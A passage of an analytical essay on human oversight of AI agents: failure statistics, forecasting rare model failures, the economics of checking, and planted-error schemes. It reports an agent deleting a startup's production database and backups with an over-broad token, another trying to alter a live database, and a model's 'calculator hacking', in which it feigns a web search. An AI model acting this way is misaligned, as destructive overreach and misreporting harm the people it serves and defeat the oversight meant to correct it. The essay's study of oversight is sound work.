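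In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane wrote that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted it in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that the agent was trying to fix a problem with login credentials. It used an access token it had found, and nobody at PocketOS had realised how much the token allowed. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the live data, and its system wiped both without requiring confirmation.

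Some details are uncertain. Part of the story comes from a "confession" that the agent wrote afterwards, and The Verge warns against taking it at face value. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Crane's post mentions a "30-hour timeline", which may not mean a 30-hour outage. The Verge reports that the data eventually came back.

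Neither deletion is good evidence that consistent agents make people careless. Lemkin's agent had been behaving erratically, and the accounts of the PocketOS case don't describe how closely anyone had been checking the agent before. Even someone watching the PocketOS agent constantly would have had only nine seconds to understand the request and stop it. This makes Anthropic's reading of its usage data less reassuring, because users who have switched from approving commands to interrupting them can stop only failures that unfold slowly enough for them to react.

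People did make earlier decisions that mattered, such as what the agent could reach and where the backups were. A run of good work by the agent may have made those decisions feel safe. That would also be complacency, but about permissions, and closer monitoring on the day would not have corrected it.

### Accidents without a denominator

Four accidents cannot show how often agents or their overseers fail, because a failure rate also depends on how many opportunities they had to fail. The list is also incomplete, since an unnoticed wrong figure in a spreadsheet doesn't make the news the way a wrecked database does. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour, which includes an agent that deleted remote copies of code after misreading an instruction and another that tried to alter a live database. Anthropic has published examples from the log, but not the total number of incidents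 or the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Dividing the one death in the Uber case by the 50,000 trips on that route would give a misleading death rate. Investigators counted the trips on that route because the death happened there, and Uber tested on many others.

Investigators also need to know how often overseers are inattentive on ordinary shifts before they can say that inattention raises the risk of an accident. Suppose they find that the overseer was inattentive in nine out of ten accidents. If overseers are inattentive just as often on ordinary shifts, inattention makes no difference to the risk. If they are inattentive on only half of ordinary shifts, an accident is nine times as likely when the overseer is inattentive. The accident files would look the same in both cases. Investigators also search much harder for lapses after a crash than anyone does after an uneventful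 trip.

Accident files also leave out the failures that overseers caught, so they make human monitoring look worse than it is. Uber's operators, for example, practised braking for dummy pedestrians and often met real ones on the road. If some operators took over in time to prevent a collision, those cases would not appear in crash investigations.

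## What statistics can infer from a record without failures

Unlike accident files, which record failures but not how many runs went well, the record of an agent that has never visibly failed contains many good runs and no failures. An overseer can still use statistics to estimate an upper limit on how often the agent fails, but the calculation rests on assumptions that a consistent agent is likely to violate.

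### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes 300 tasks, someone checks every result against an independent standard, and all 300 pass. If each task has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^300. An agent that fails one task in 1,000 would produce a clean record 74% of the time, so the overseer cannot rule that rate out. An agent that fails one in 50 would produce one only 0.2% of the time.

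By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. After n clean tasks, the highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 clean tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. To lower that bound to one failure in 10,000, the overseer would need about 30,000 clean tasks. At five minutes per check, that is 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work.

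The rule assumes that the checker would have noticed any failure. If the checker notices only a share d of failures, the bound rises to about 3/(nd). Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment fixed 39% of silent defects. A reviewer who catches failures at that rate and has found none in 300 results can rule out only failure rates above about 2.6%. An overseer who stops checking will also record no failures, but that record puts no bound on the failure rate.

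### How much the starting belief matters

The 95% bound does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this agent's failure rate is below 1%. A statement of that kind needs a prior, which is a belief about the failure rate before seeing the record. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n clean tasks, Bayes' theorem then gives

P(rate below x) = 1 − (1 − x)^(n+1)

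After 300 tasks without a failure, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.99%, almost the same figure as the rule of three gives. The chance that the next task fails is 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of tasks so far, or one in 302.

A uniform prior is a strange belief about a working agent, because it implies a 50% chance that the agent fails most of its tasks. The table shows the results from other priors after the same 300 tasks without a failure.

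| Belief before the 300 tasks | Chance that the next task fails | 95% probability that the failure rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100% | 0.17% | 0.64% |
| About 2%, held as firmly as if from 1,000 earlier tasks with 20 failures | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Even odds that the agent never fails, otherwise uniform | 0.001% | 0% |

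In the last row, an agent that sometimes fails would be unlikely to get through 300 tasks without a failure, so the clean record makes it 99.7% probable that the agent is perfect. Few people could justify that row's prior for a system that picks its words partly at random. But with the same record, the chance of a failure on the next task differs by a factor of more than 1,000 between the two most extreme rows.

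In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used the Jeffreys prior so that kinds of misbehaviour with a count of zero would not get an estimated rate of zero. A uniform prior would have roughly doubled the estimates for those kinds.

### Why consistency can make a clean record less informative

Imagine two agents that each fail 5% of the time. The first fails at random. The second always succeeds on 95% of task types and always fails on the other 5%. An overseer checks 300 runs, 30 on each of ten types of task. The first agent has about one chance in five million of a clean record. The second has a 60% chance, because its record is clean whenever it can do all ten types. For the second agent, the first run of each type shows whether it can do that type, and the other 29 add no information.

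The formula for correlated votes gives the size of this loss. Survey statisticians call its denominator, 1 + (m − 1)r, the design effect. Here m is the number of runs of each kind and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With 30 runs of each kind and a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 27.1, so the 300 runs are equivalent to about 11 independent ones (300/27.1). The shortcut 3/n is too rough for so few runs, but solving (1 − p)^11 = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 24%, compared with 1% if the runs were independent. Even a correlation of 0.1 would raise the bound to about 4%.

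These figures are illustrative, and the correlation of 0.9 is an assumption. The overseer cannot estimate the correlation from the record, because that requires seeing whether failures cluster in certain kinds of task, and the record contains no failures. Correlations of zero and 0.9 fit 300 passes equally well. Any estimate has to come from other evidence, such as Mehta's finding that coding agents fixed most bugs either every time or never.

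The 24% bound also applies only to work drawn from the wider range of tasks that the ten kinds represent. If the agent will do only those ten kinds, in the same proportions, the bound returns to 1%. A consistent agent's clean record is therefore good evidence only about familiar work. An overseer who expects new work should spread the checks over more kinds of task. With the same assumed correlation, the same 300 checks spread over 100 kinds, with three runs of each, would be equivalent to about 107 independent runs and would lower the bound to 2.8%.

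### Russell's chicken

All these calculations assume that future tasks will resemble past ones. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and then one day wrings its neck. A chicken that started with a uniform prior and applied Bayes' theorem would have thought being killed less likely every morning, and least likely on the morning it happened. To predict its death, the chicken needed to know why the man was feeding it, which it could not have learned from another hundred feedings.

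An overseer's record can similarly lose its value when the tasks, the users or the model change. New tasks may be of a kind that the agent always fails. New users may phrase things differently or look for weaknesses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a request, with no intent to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

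A change of model is easier to spot but hard to account for. Suppose an agent completed 3,000 tasks without failure before its developer replaced the model, and has completed another 100 without failure since. Counting all the tasks gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, while counting only the new ones gives 3%. The right bound depends on how similar the two models are, which the overseer cannot learn from the counts. Pan and colleagues take the cautious view that reliability evidence expires when the model, the documents it retrieves or its tools change, and that operators should retest whatever the change affects.

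A model's behaviour can also drift while its name stays the same. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the typical rate varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers encountered the limits of failure-free records long before AI agents existed. A common target for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that no practical amount of testing could show that complex software meets such a target.

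In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

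Fixing bugs as testing reveals them does not shorten the wait enough. Each remaining bug is rarer than the one before, so it takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

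Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the first failure could appear after 16 days of testing on average, even at the target failure rate. An agent that seldom has to do anything dangerous is a little like this, since a developer could rehearse a year's worth of database merges in an afternoon. But someone or something also has to judge whether each merge was right, and Butler and Finelli point out that judging a result often takes longer than running the test.

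Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. For an observer who starts out ignorant, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so there are even odds that it will last as long again as it already has. Much the same is true of tasks. With a uniform prior, 300 clean tasks give even odds that the next 300 will also be clean, but only a 3% chance that the next 10,000 will be.

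Anyone who claims more reliability than a record without failures supports must get that confidence from somewhere else. In one simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, the median time to failure is the observer's starting estimate plus the hours of testing without failure. To arrive at a median of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer must have started with an estimate of 999,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini looked for grounds for such strong prior beliefs and found none that were adequate. A developer's past successes are usually too few. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

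They suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on such software. Draft British guidance for nuclear plants, for example, did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

Faster computers have since made much longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge this but argue that the main obstacle then becomes doubt about the test itself, such as whether the program that grades the results can be trusted. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit, although other writers had credited them with one. How low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. Few overseers of office agents need a rate as low as one in a billion, and a developer with automatic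 grading could manage the 30,000 runs needed to show a rate of one in 10,000. The rate an overseer needs depends on how serious a failure would be.

### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only the fact that every run passed, but some runs may have come closer to failing than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, uses those differences to forecast failures that testers have not yet seen.

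Researchers can forecast failures in real use by first measuring each test query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour if it answers that query once. A query can produce a safe answer and still have a p of one in 1,000. The researchers convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study record floods and heatwaves, suggests that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should lie on a straight line when plotted against that score. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of queries expected in real use.

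For example, suppose that the riskiest query in 100 has a p of 10^−8 and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10^−4. The exponent halves with this tenfold increase in queries, and the forecast assumes that it halves again with each further tenfold increase. The forecast p is then 10^−2 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10^−1 for the riskiest in 100,000. A tester who ran only 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failures.

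Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer.

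The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, so it does not protect against failures that arise when real queries differ from the test queries. It also works best when failures are erratic. If a model handles nearly every kind of query safely but fails on one rare kind every time, a test that misses that kind will contain no near misses to extrapolate from.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) measured the chance that a model's reply to real user messages flagged as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest messages was too low for all eleven models they tested. Their remedy is to train the model so that the forecast fits it better. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 3.2 with gentler training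 on the toxic messages. They trained only small models, of up to 8 billion parameters, and warn that a model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Developers who can experiment on a model can estimate how often it fails by making failures more common and then correcting for the increase, a technique called importance sampling. Angell and colleagues altered models' internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. If the altered model is 200 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/200 of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures.

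A single safe answer is weak evidence that a model will keep answering safely. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its top-scoring token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it sampled tokens randomly and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Consistent failures are the easiest to measure by targeted sampling, once someone has found them. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school maths problems. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when a certain fraction was 2/7. Estimating an error rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% would take about ten million ordinary samples. By sampling error-prone values more often and correcting for the oversampling, the team needed up to 156 times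 fewer samples for the same precision. For one model, the reduction grew from about 4-fold to 16-fold when they took a majority vote of 16 answers instead of 4, because voting removed the random errors and left the repeated ones. But they had to leave out combinations of model and problem with too few observed failures.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models produce rare, extreme responses, without access to the models' internals. They grade each response by severity and raise the threshold in stages. If one in ten prompts passes the first threshold, and one in ten of those passes the next, and so on, four stages reach a one-in-10,000 event. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long responses. However, their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and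 they caution that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

The study closest to real use is by Williams and colleagues. They took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour in those replies before the model's release. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the later rates on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the test software did not match the real service.

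Even a simulation at this scale is likely to miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing it, while a service that handled a billion would have about 100 such failures on average.

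## Models of how much checking rare but severe errors justify

An overseer with a good estimate of how often an agent fails still has to decide whether the next action is worth checking. In the simplest model, the overseer compares the resources a check takes with the loss it would prevent on average.

### The value of a check

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if the error goes through, d the chance that a check catches the error in time to prevent the loss, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. A check removes a share d of that loss, so it is worth making when

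p × L × d > c

Suppose an agent issues refunds and gets one in 20 wrong, at a cost of $200 per error, so the expected loss is $10 per refund. The same agent also merges customer accounts and gets only one in 2,000 wrong, but each error costs $100,000, so the expected loss is $50 per merge. An unchecked merge therefore loses five times as much on average as an unchecked refund, even though the agent's error rate is 100 times lower for merges. If a reviewer catches 80% of either kind of error, a check saves an average of $8 per refund and $40 per merge. If each check takes a few minutes of the reviewer's time and costs $6, both are worth making.

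After months of correct merges, the reviewer may start to skim. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.1, checking a merge saves only $5 and no longer covers its cost, although the merges are as dangerous as before. A manager might order a second and third review. If the reviews are independent, the second catches a tenth of the errors that the first missed and saves $4.50, and the third saves $4.05, so both lose money too. It would take 16 such reviews, at $96 per merge, to catch 80% of the errors. In practice they probably would not be independent, because a second person who skims the same closing note is likely to miss the same error. Getting one reviewer to pay attention again would save another $35 per merge, so the manager could spend up to that much on it.

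Checks also stop some good work. If a reviewer wrongly blocks a share f of correct actions, and each of these mistakes costs r, the condition becomes

p d L − (1 − p) f r > c

When errors are rare, nearly every action is correct, so even a small f matters. If checks block 2% of correct merges and each delay costs $100, these delays add about $2 to the average cost of a check.

Under the original rule, a check stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below c / (Ld), which is 3.75% for refunds and 0.0075%, or about one in 13,000, for merges. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate would take about 80 verified refunds or about 40,000 verified merges, all without an error. A month of clean work might therefore justify relaxing checks on refunds, but it is almost no reason to relax them on merges.

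### When checking less is rational

People can also check more or less thoroughly. Suppose that catching a share d of errors takes effort worth $12.50 × d², so that each further improvement is harder than the last. For an error that costs L, the total cost per action is

pL(1 − d) + 12.5d²

and it is lowest when d = pL / 25. The table applies this to errors that cost $200 each.

| Agent's error rate | Best share of errors to catch | Errors missed per 1,000 actions | Cost of checking per action | Total cost per action |
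|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20 | $8.00 | $12.00 |
| 6.25% | 50% | 31 | $3.13 | $9.38 |
| 1% | 8% | 9 | $0.08 | $1.92 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 6.25%, a person following the best policy misses more errors. The total cost still falls, because the saving in effort outweighs the extra losses. So someone who catches a smaller share of errors, or misses more of them, is not necessarily checking too little. But if the error rate is 1% and each error costs $2,000, the best policy again catches 80% of errors.

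Psychological models of monitoring similarly assume that how often people look at something depends on how valuable looking is and how much effort it takes. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) notes that some theorists therefore consider it adaptive to verify reliable automation less. In its experiment, 193 people chose vehicles for 120 simulated missions with advice from a computer that was reliable either 65% or 90% of the time. People with the more reliable computer decided faster and more accurately overall. When people were shown how the computer had calculated its scores, lower reliability no longer led them to reject more good advice, but the explanation did not protect them against accepting the more reliable computer's rare bad advice. An explanation is of little use to people who have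 stopped checking, and stopping may have been sensible here because the performance bonus was at most 18 Australian dollars, or 15 cents per mission.

*Understanding Is Key*, a field study of railway signallers who worked with automation, found some evidence of this kind of adjustment. Signallers tended to monitor actively between interventions and more passively in quiet periods, which suggests that they saved their effort for when they expected to make a decision. But they also differed considerably in how much they monitored under similar conditions. Unless monitoring was much harder for some signallers than for others, they cannot all have been monitoring at the best rate.

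### Measuring complacency against an optimum

Moray and Inagaki's test for complacency requires this kind of calculation to determine how often the operator should look. They also object that a charge of complacency blames the operator for behaviour that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design", in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. If a manager gives one reviewer 400 merges an hour, the reviewer will miss most of the errors because of that workload.

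In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) used a model to estimate the best way to divide attention in the flight simulator and how far participants fell short of it. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but they improved over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this improvement does not fit complacency. If growing trust had been making people neglect the gauges, their monitoring should have become less efficient.

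In the same model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. The checking rule implies that it should, if each look has a cost and the loss from a missed fault stays the same. The original experiment set no costs for missing a gauge fault or neglecting the joystick, so any such optimum depends on the costs the modeller assigns. An employer judging whether a reviewer is complacent has the same problem until someone puts a figure on L.

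Moray and Inagaki's argument allows that people may look too seldom, and there is reason to expect that they do. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots and other operators, people whose systems fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of errors. Suppose a reviewer thinks that the agent gets one merge in 20,000 wrong when it actually gets one in 2,000 wrong. A careful check then appears to save $4 when it saves $40. The check costs $6, so the reviewer skips it, which is reasonable given what they believe.

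### Why vigilance becomes more expensive to buy

In the calculations so far, the person who checks also bears the loss. At work, the employer usually bears most of the loss, while the reviewer makes the effort to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, showed that because of this split, paying reviewers to stay vigilant gets harder as AI improves. They call this the human–AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out a more general version of the model.

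In this version, the AI is wrong with probability p. A worker chooses how much effort e to put into checking, at a personal cost c(e), and catches an error with probability q(e). The employer cannot see the effort, so pay depends on whether the final result is correct. The worker knows p, cares only about money and effort, and can never receive less than zero for a task. If the employer pays R for each correct result, the worker's expected pay is

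R × (1 − p + p × q(e))

Extra effort increases this only through the last term, which shrinks as p falls. The worker stops adding effort when the gain from a little more, R p q′(e), equals its cost, c′(e). R must therefore grow in proportion to 1/p to keep effort at the same level.

Suppose a careful check costs a worker $6 of effort and catches 80% of errors. Checking raises the chance of a correct result by 0.8p, so R must be at least $6 / (0.8p) to make the check worthwhile for the worker. That is $150 when the AI gets one action in 20 wrong and $15,000 when it gets one in 2,000 wrong. The worker would collect the $15,000 on nearly every merge, mostly for results the AI had already got right. The check saves the employer only $40 per merge, so the employer would not offer $15,000, even though the effort costs the worker only $6.

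Fines would be much cheaper on average, but the model rules them out because it doesn't let pay fall below zero. A fine of $15,000 for each missed error would provide the same incentive and cost a careful worker an average of only $1.50 per merge, but few people would accept a job in which one oversight could cost them that much.

More elaborate bonuses help up to a point. Suppose the employer pays a bonus only if all 2,000 merges in a batch are correct. This happens 37% of the time if the worker checks nothing and 82% if the worker checks everything. A bonus of about $26,600 is enough to make checking worthwhile for the worker, and it costs the employer about $11 per merge on average. But if the AI becomes 100 times as accurate and the batch stays the same size, the cost rises to about $750 per merge. Yin and colleagues prove that pay based only on accuracy must grow without limit as p approaches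 zero, however the bonus is structured, although their general lower bound grows much more slowly than 1/p. To decide whether to pay the bonus, the employer also has to find out whether all 2,000 merges were correct, which duplicates the worker's job.

One proposal is for the employer to plant errors it already knows how to correct and pay the worker a bonus for each one they correct. If one action in 20 contains a planted error, checking catches 80% of them, and the bonus is $150, a worker who checks earns an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $150, or $6 per action, however accurate the AI is. This works only if the worker cannot tell planted errors from real ones.

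Without such a scheme, a firm may rationally delay adopting AI, accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, according to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research. Other economic models have similar results. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans show that an employer who wants human effort is more likely to invest less in the AI's reliability. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, Colliard and Zhao (2025) find that better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, which raises the pay needed to prevent shirking.

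Consistent failure can make oversight cheaper, as long as someone knows which kind of case fails. Wharton advises firms to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose the one bad merge in 2,000 always falls among 20 merges of a recognisable kind, such as those between customers with the same name. Checking those 20 takes $120 of effort, compared with $12,000 for all 2,000. The chance of an error in each is one in 20, so the necessary payment per correct result falls from $15,000 to $150.

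These models describe what self-interested workers would do and do not measure what real reviewers do. Many reviewers take pride in their work or fear losing their jobs, and an employer can sometimes observe effort directly, for example by checking whether a reviewer opened both accounts before approving a merge. Workers also differ in skill. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that tiny differences in the ability to verify AI output can lead rational workers to behave very differently. The basic rule has this property too. If a check costs $6 and the expected loss is $50, someone who catches 13% of errors should check every merge, while someone who catches 11% should check none.

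### Trust that depends on the action

A single level of trust in an agent cannot produce the right amount of checking for both refunds and merges. Lee and See describe two ways besides calibration in which trust can match ability. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of ability. Specificity is whether trust applies to particular functions and follows changes over time.

Suppose the agent handles equal numbers of refunds and merges, and about 2.5% of its work is wrong. An overseer who expects that error rate for both tasks is well calibrated overall, but expects half as many refund errors as there are and about 50 times as many merge errors. This trust lacks functional specificity. The people who formed one level of trust in three displays of different reliability seem to have had the same problem. The trust of Holland and Neyedli's participants lacked temporal specificity,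 since it did not change as the computer's advice got worse. The small difference between bids for better and worse AIs in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues looks like poor resolution.

A generally trusting person may still monitor well. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of potential complacency caught 53.4% of failures under constant automation, while low scorers caught 18.7%. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

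The three properties all compare trust with ability, so none of them accounts for severity. An overseer whose trust was perfect on all three would trust the agent far more with merges than with refunds, but should still check the merges first. The amount of checking has to depend on the expected loss that a check can prevent, and the overseer's trust provides only the estimate of p.

Systems that use the AI's confidence to decide which cases people check can choose the wrong ones. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy in their study was to automate the confident cases and give the uncertain ones to people. That policy makes sense when every error costs about the same. Applied to the support agent, it would send refunds, at 95% confidence, to a person and let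 merges, at 99.95%, go through unread. Sorting by the product of p and L would put merges first, because a check is worth $40 on a merge and $8 on a refund.

### Where expected loss misleads

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's safety score much like an expected loss. They multiply the chance that the agent breaks a safety constraint by the average severity of the violations, and subtract the result from 1. A mild violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. An agent that commits a severe violation on 1% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a mild violation on 4%.

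Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of their overall average because small gains elsewhere could offset severe violations. If an agent scored 0.8 on consistency, predictability and robustness and had a perfect safety record, the average of the four would be 0.85. Severe violations on 1% of tasks would lower that only to 0.8475, and raising consistency from 0.8 to 0.81 would make up the difference. They treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint, which prevents this trade-off. But the safety score still treats four mild violations as equal to one severe one, whereas in the refund and merge example, one bad merge does as much harm as 500 bad refunds.

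Even with accurate dollar figures, expected loss doesn't account for whether anyone can recover from an error. Ten thousand unchecked refunds and 2,000 unchecked merges both have an expected loss of $100,000. The refunds produce about 500 losses of $200 each, which a firm with $60,000 in reserve could probably cover from its income. The merges have a 63% chance of producing at least one $100,000 error, which could close the firm. The long-run average is a poor guide here because a closed firm cannot make the money back on later merges. It is also a poor guide for deaths and for records that nobody can restore. An overseer has reason to check for such harms even when checking costs more than it is expected to save, much as people buy insurance that costs more than its average payout.

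The average loss can also be hard to estimate, because a few enormous losses may account for most of it. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed and often describe them with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(m / x)^α

where m is the smallest possible loss and a lower α means a heavier tail. If m is $100 and α is 1.1, half of all errors cost less than about $190, but the average is $1,100. About half of that average comes from the one error in 2,000 that costs more than $100,000. An overseer who has recorded 100 errors has a 95% chance of never having seen one of those, and would typically put L at half its true value or less. If α is 1 or lower, the average is infinite and the checking rule no longer gives a usable answer.

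Often nobody knows L. At PocketOS, nobody had realised how much the agent's access token allowed, so nobody could have estimated the loss from the request that deleted the database. In such cases the overseer can use the rule to calculate how large the loss would have to be to justify a check. With an error rate of one in 2,000, a detection rate of 80% and a cost of $6 per check, this threshold is $15,000. Judging whether a command could plausibly do $15,000 of damage is much easier than estimating the damage exactly. The threshold still depends on p, which is also uncertain when failures are rare.

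Safety engineers often set a limit on the probability of the worst outcomes instead of estimating their cost in money. Rabanser and colleagues cite a standard whose strictest level requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000. Suppose a firm carries out 5,000 merges a year and will accept at most a 1% chance that any of them wrongly destroys a customer's records. No more than two merges in a million can then go wrong undetected. If the agent gets one merge in 2,000 wrong, the reviewer would have to catch 99.6% of the errors, whereas participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 39% of the silent defects. The firm has to set the 1% limit by judgement, and a stricter limit might rule out the agent altogether. If the firm kept a copy of both accounts for a month after each merge, any mistake noticed within that month could be fixed in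 a few minutes instead of costing $100,000.

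## Trials of ways to help overseers catch rare failures

A firm that needs its reviewer to catch 99.6% of bad merges can try to make the reviewer more attentive or arrange the work so that less depends on the reviewer. Researchers have tested several ways of making people more attentive, mostly with simulated machines and X-ray images rather than AI agents. People have recommended rearranging the work more often than they have tested it.

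### Handing the task back

People in the flight simulator neglected gauges that a computer was also monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether temporarily giving the gauges back to people would help. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been monitoring badly took over. Control groups never did. All groups caught few of the computer's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the computer resumed monitoring, both groups that had used the handover caught significantly more.

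The handover took up ten of the 90 minutes. The same share of an eight-hour day is 53 minutes, which is a lot of manual merging for a firm that bought an agent to do that work. The experiment followed people for only about 40 minutes after the handover, so it doesn't show whether the benefit of one session would last a day or a week. It also doesn't isolate the cause, because the handover gave people a change of routine, practice at finding faults and far more faults to find, and any of these might have helped.

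### Planted failures

Airport screeners have the same problem as someone who oversees a good agent, because almost every bag is harmless. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1% to 4% of bags. The screener learns immediately whether a threat was planted, then examines the bag again without it. The planted images make threats more common, give feedback and produce a score for each screener. People suggested artificial signals for radar operators and factory inspectors as early as the 1960s.

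*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners had seen at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation above average on the planted images had nearly 50% better odds of finding a real item, which would mean finding about 85% of them, compared with 79% for an average screener.

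The scores are therefore informative but too high, because screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps partly because screeners had come to recognise the images. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least a tenth of its images a year. Some planted images also look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) estimates that about one in six does, often because the weapon lies at an odd angle to everything else. Removing the badly aligned images would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Easy bags had a larger effect, since leaving out the simplest ones lowered the detection rate by about ten percentage points. Someone who plants errors in an agent's work should likewise put some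 of them in long, complicated parts.

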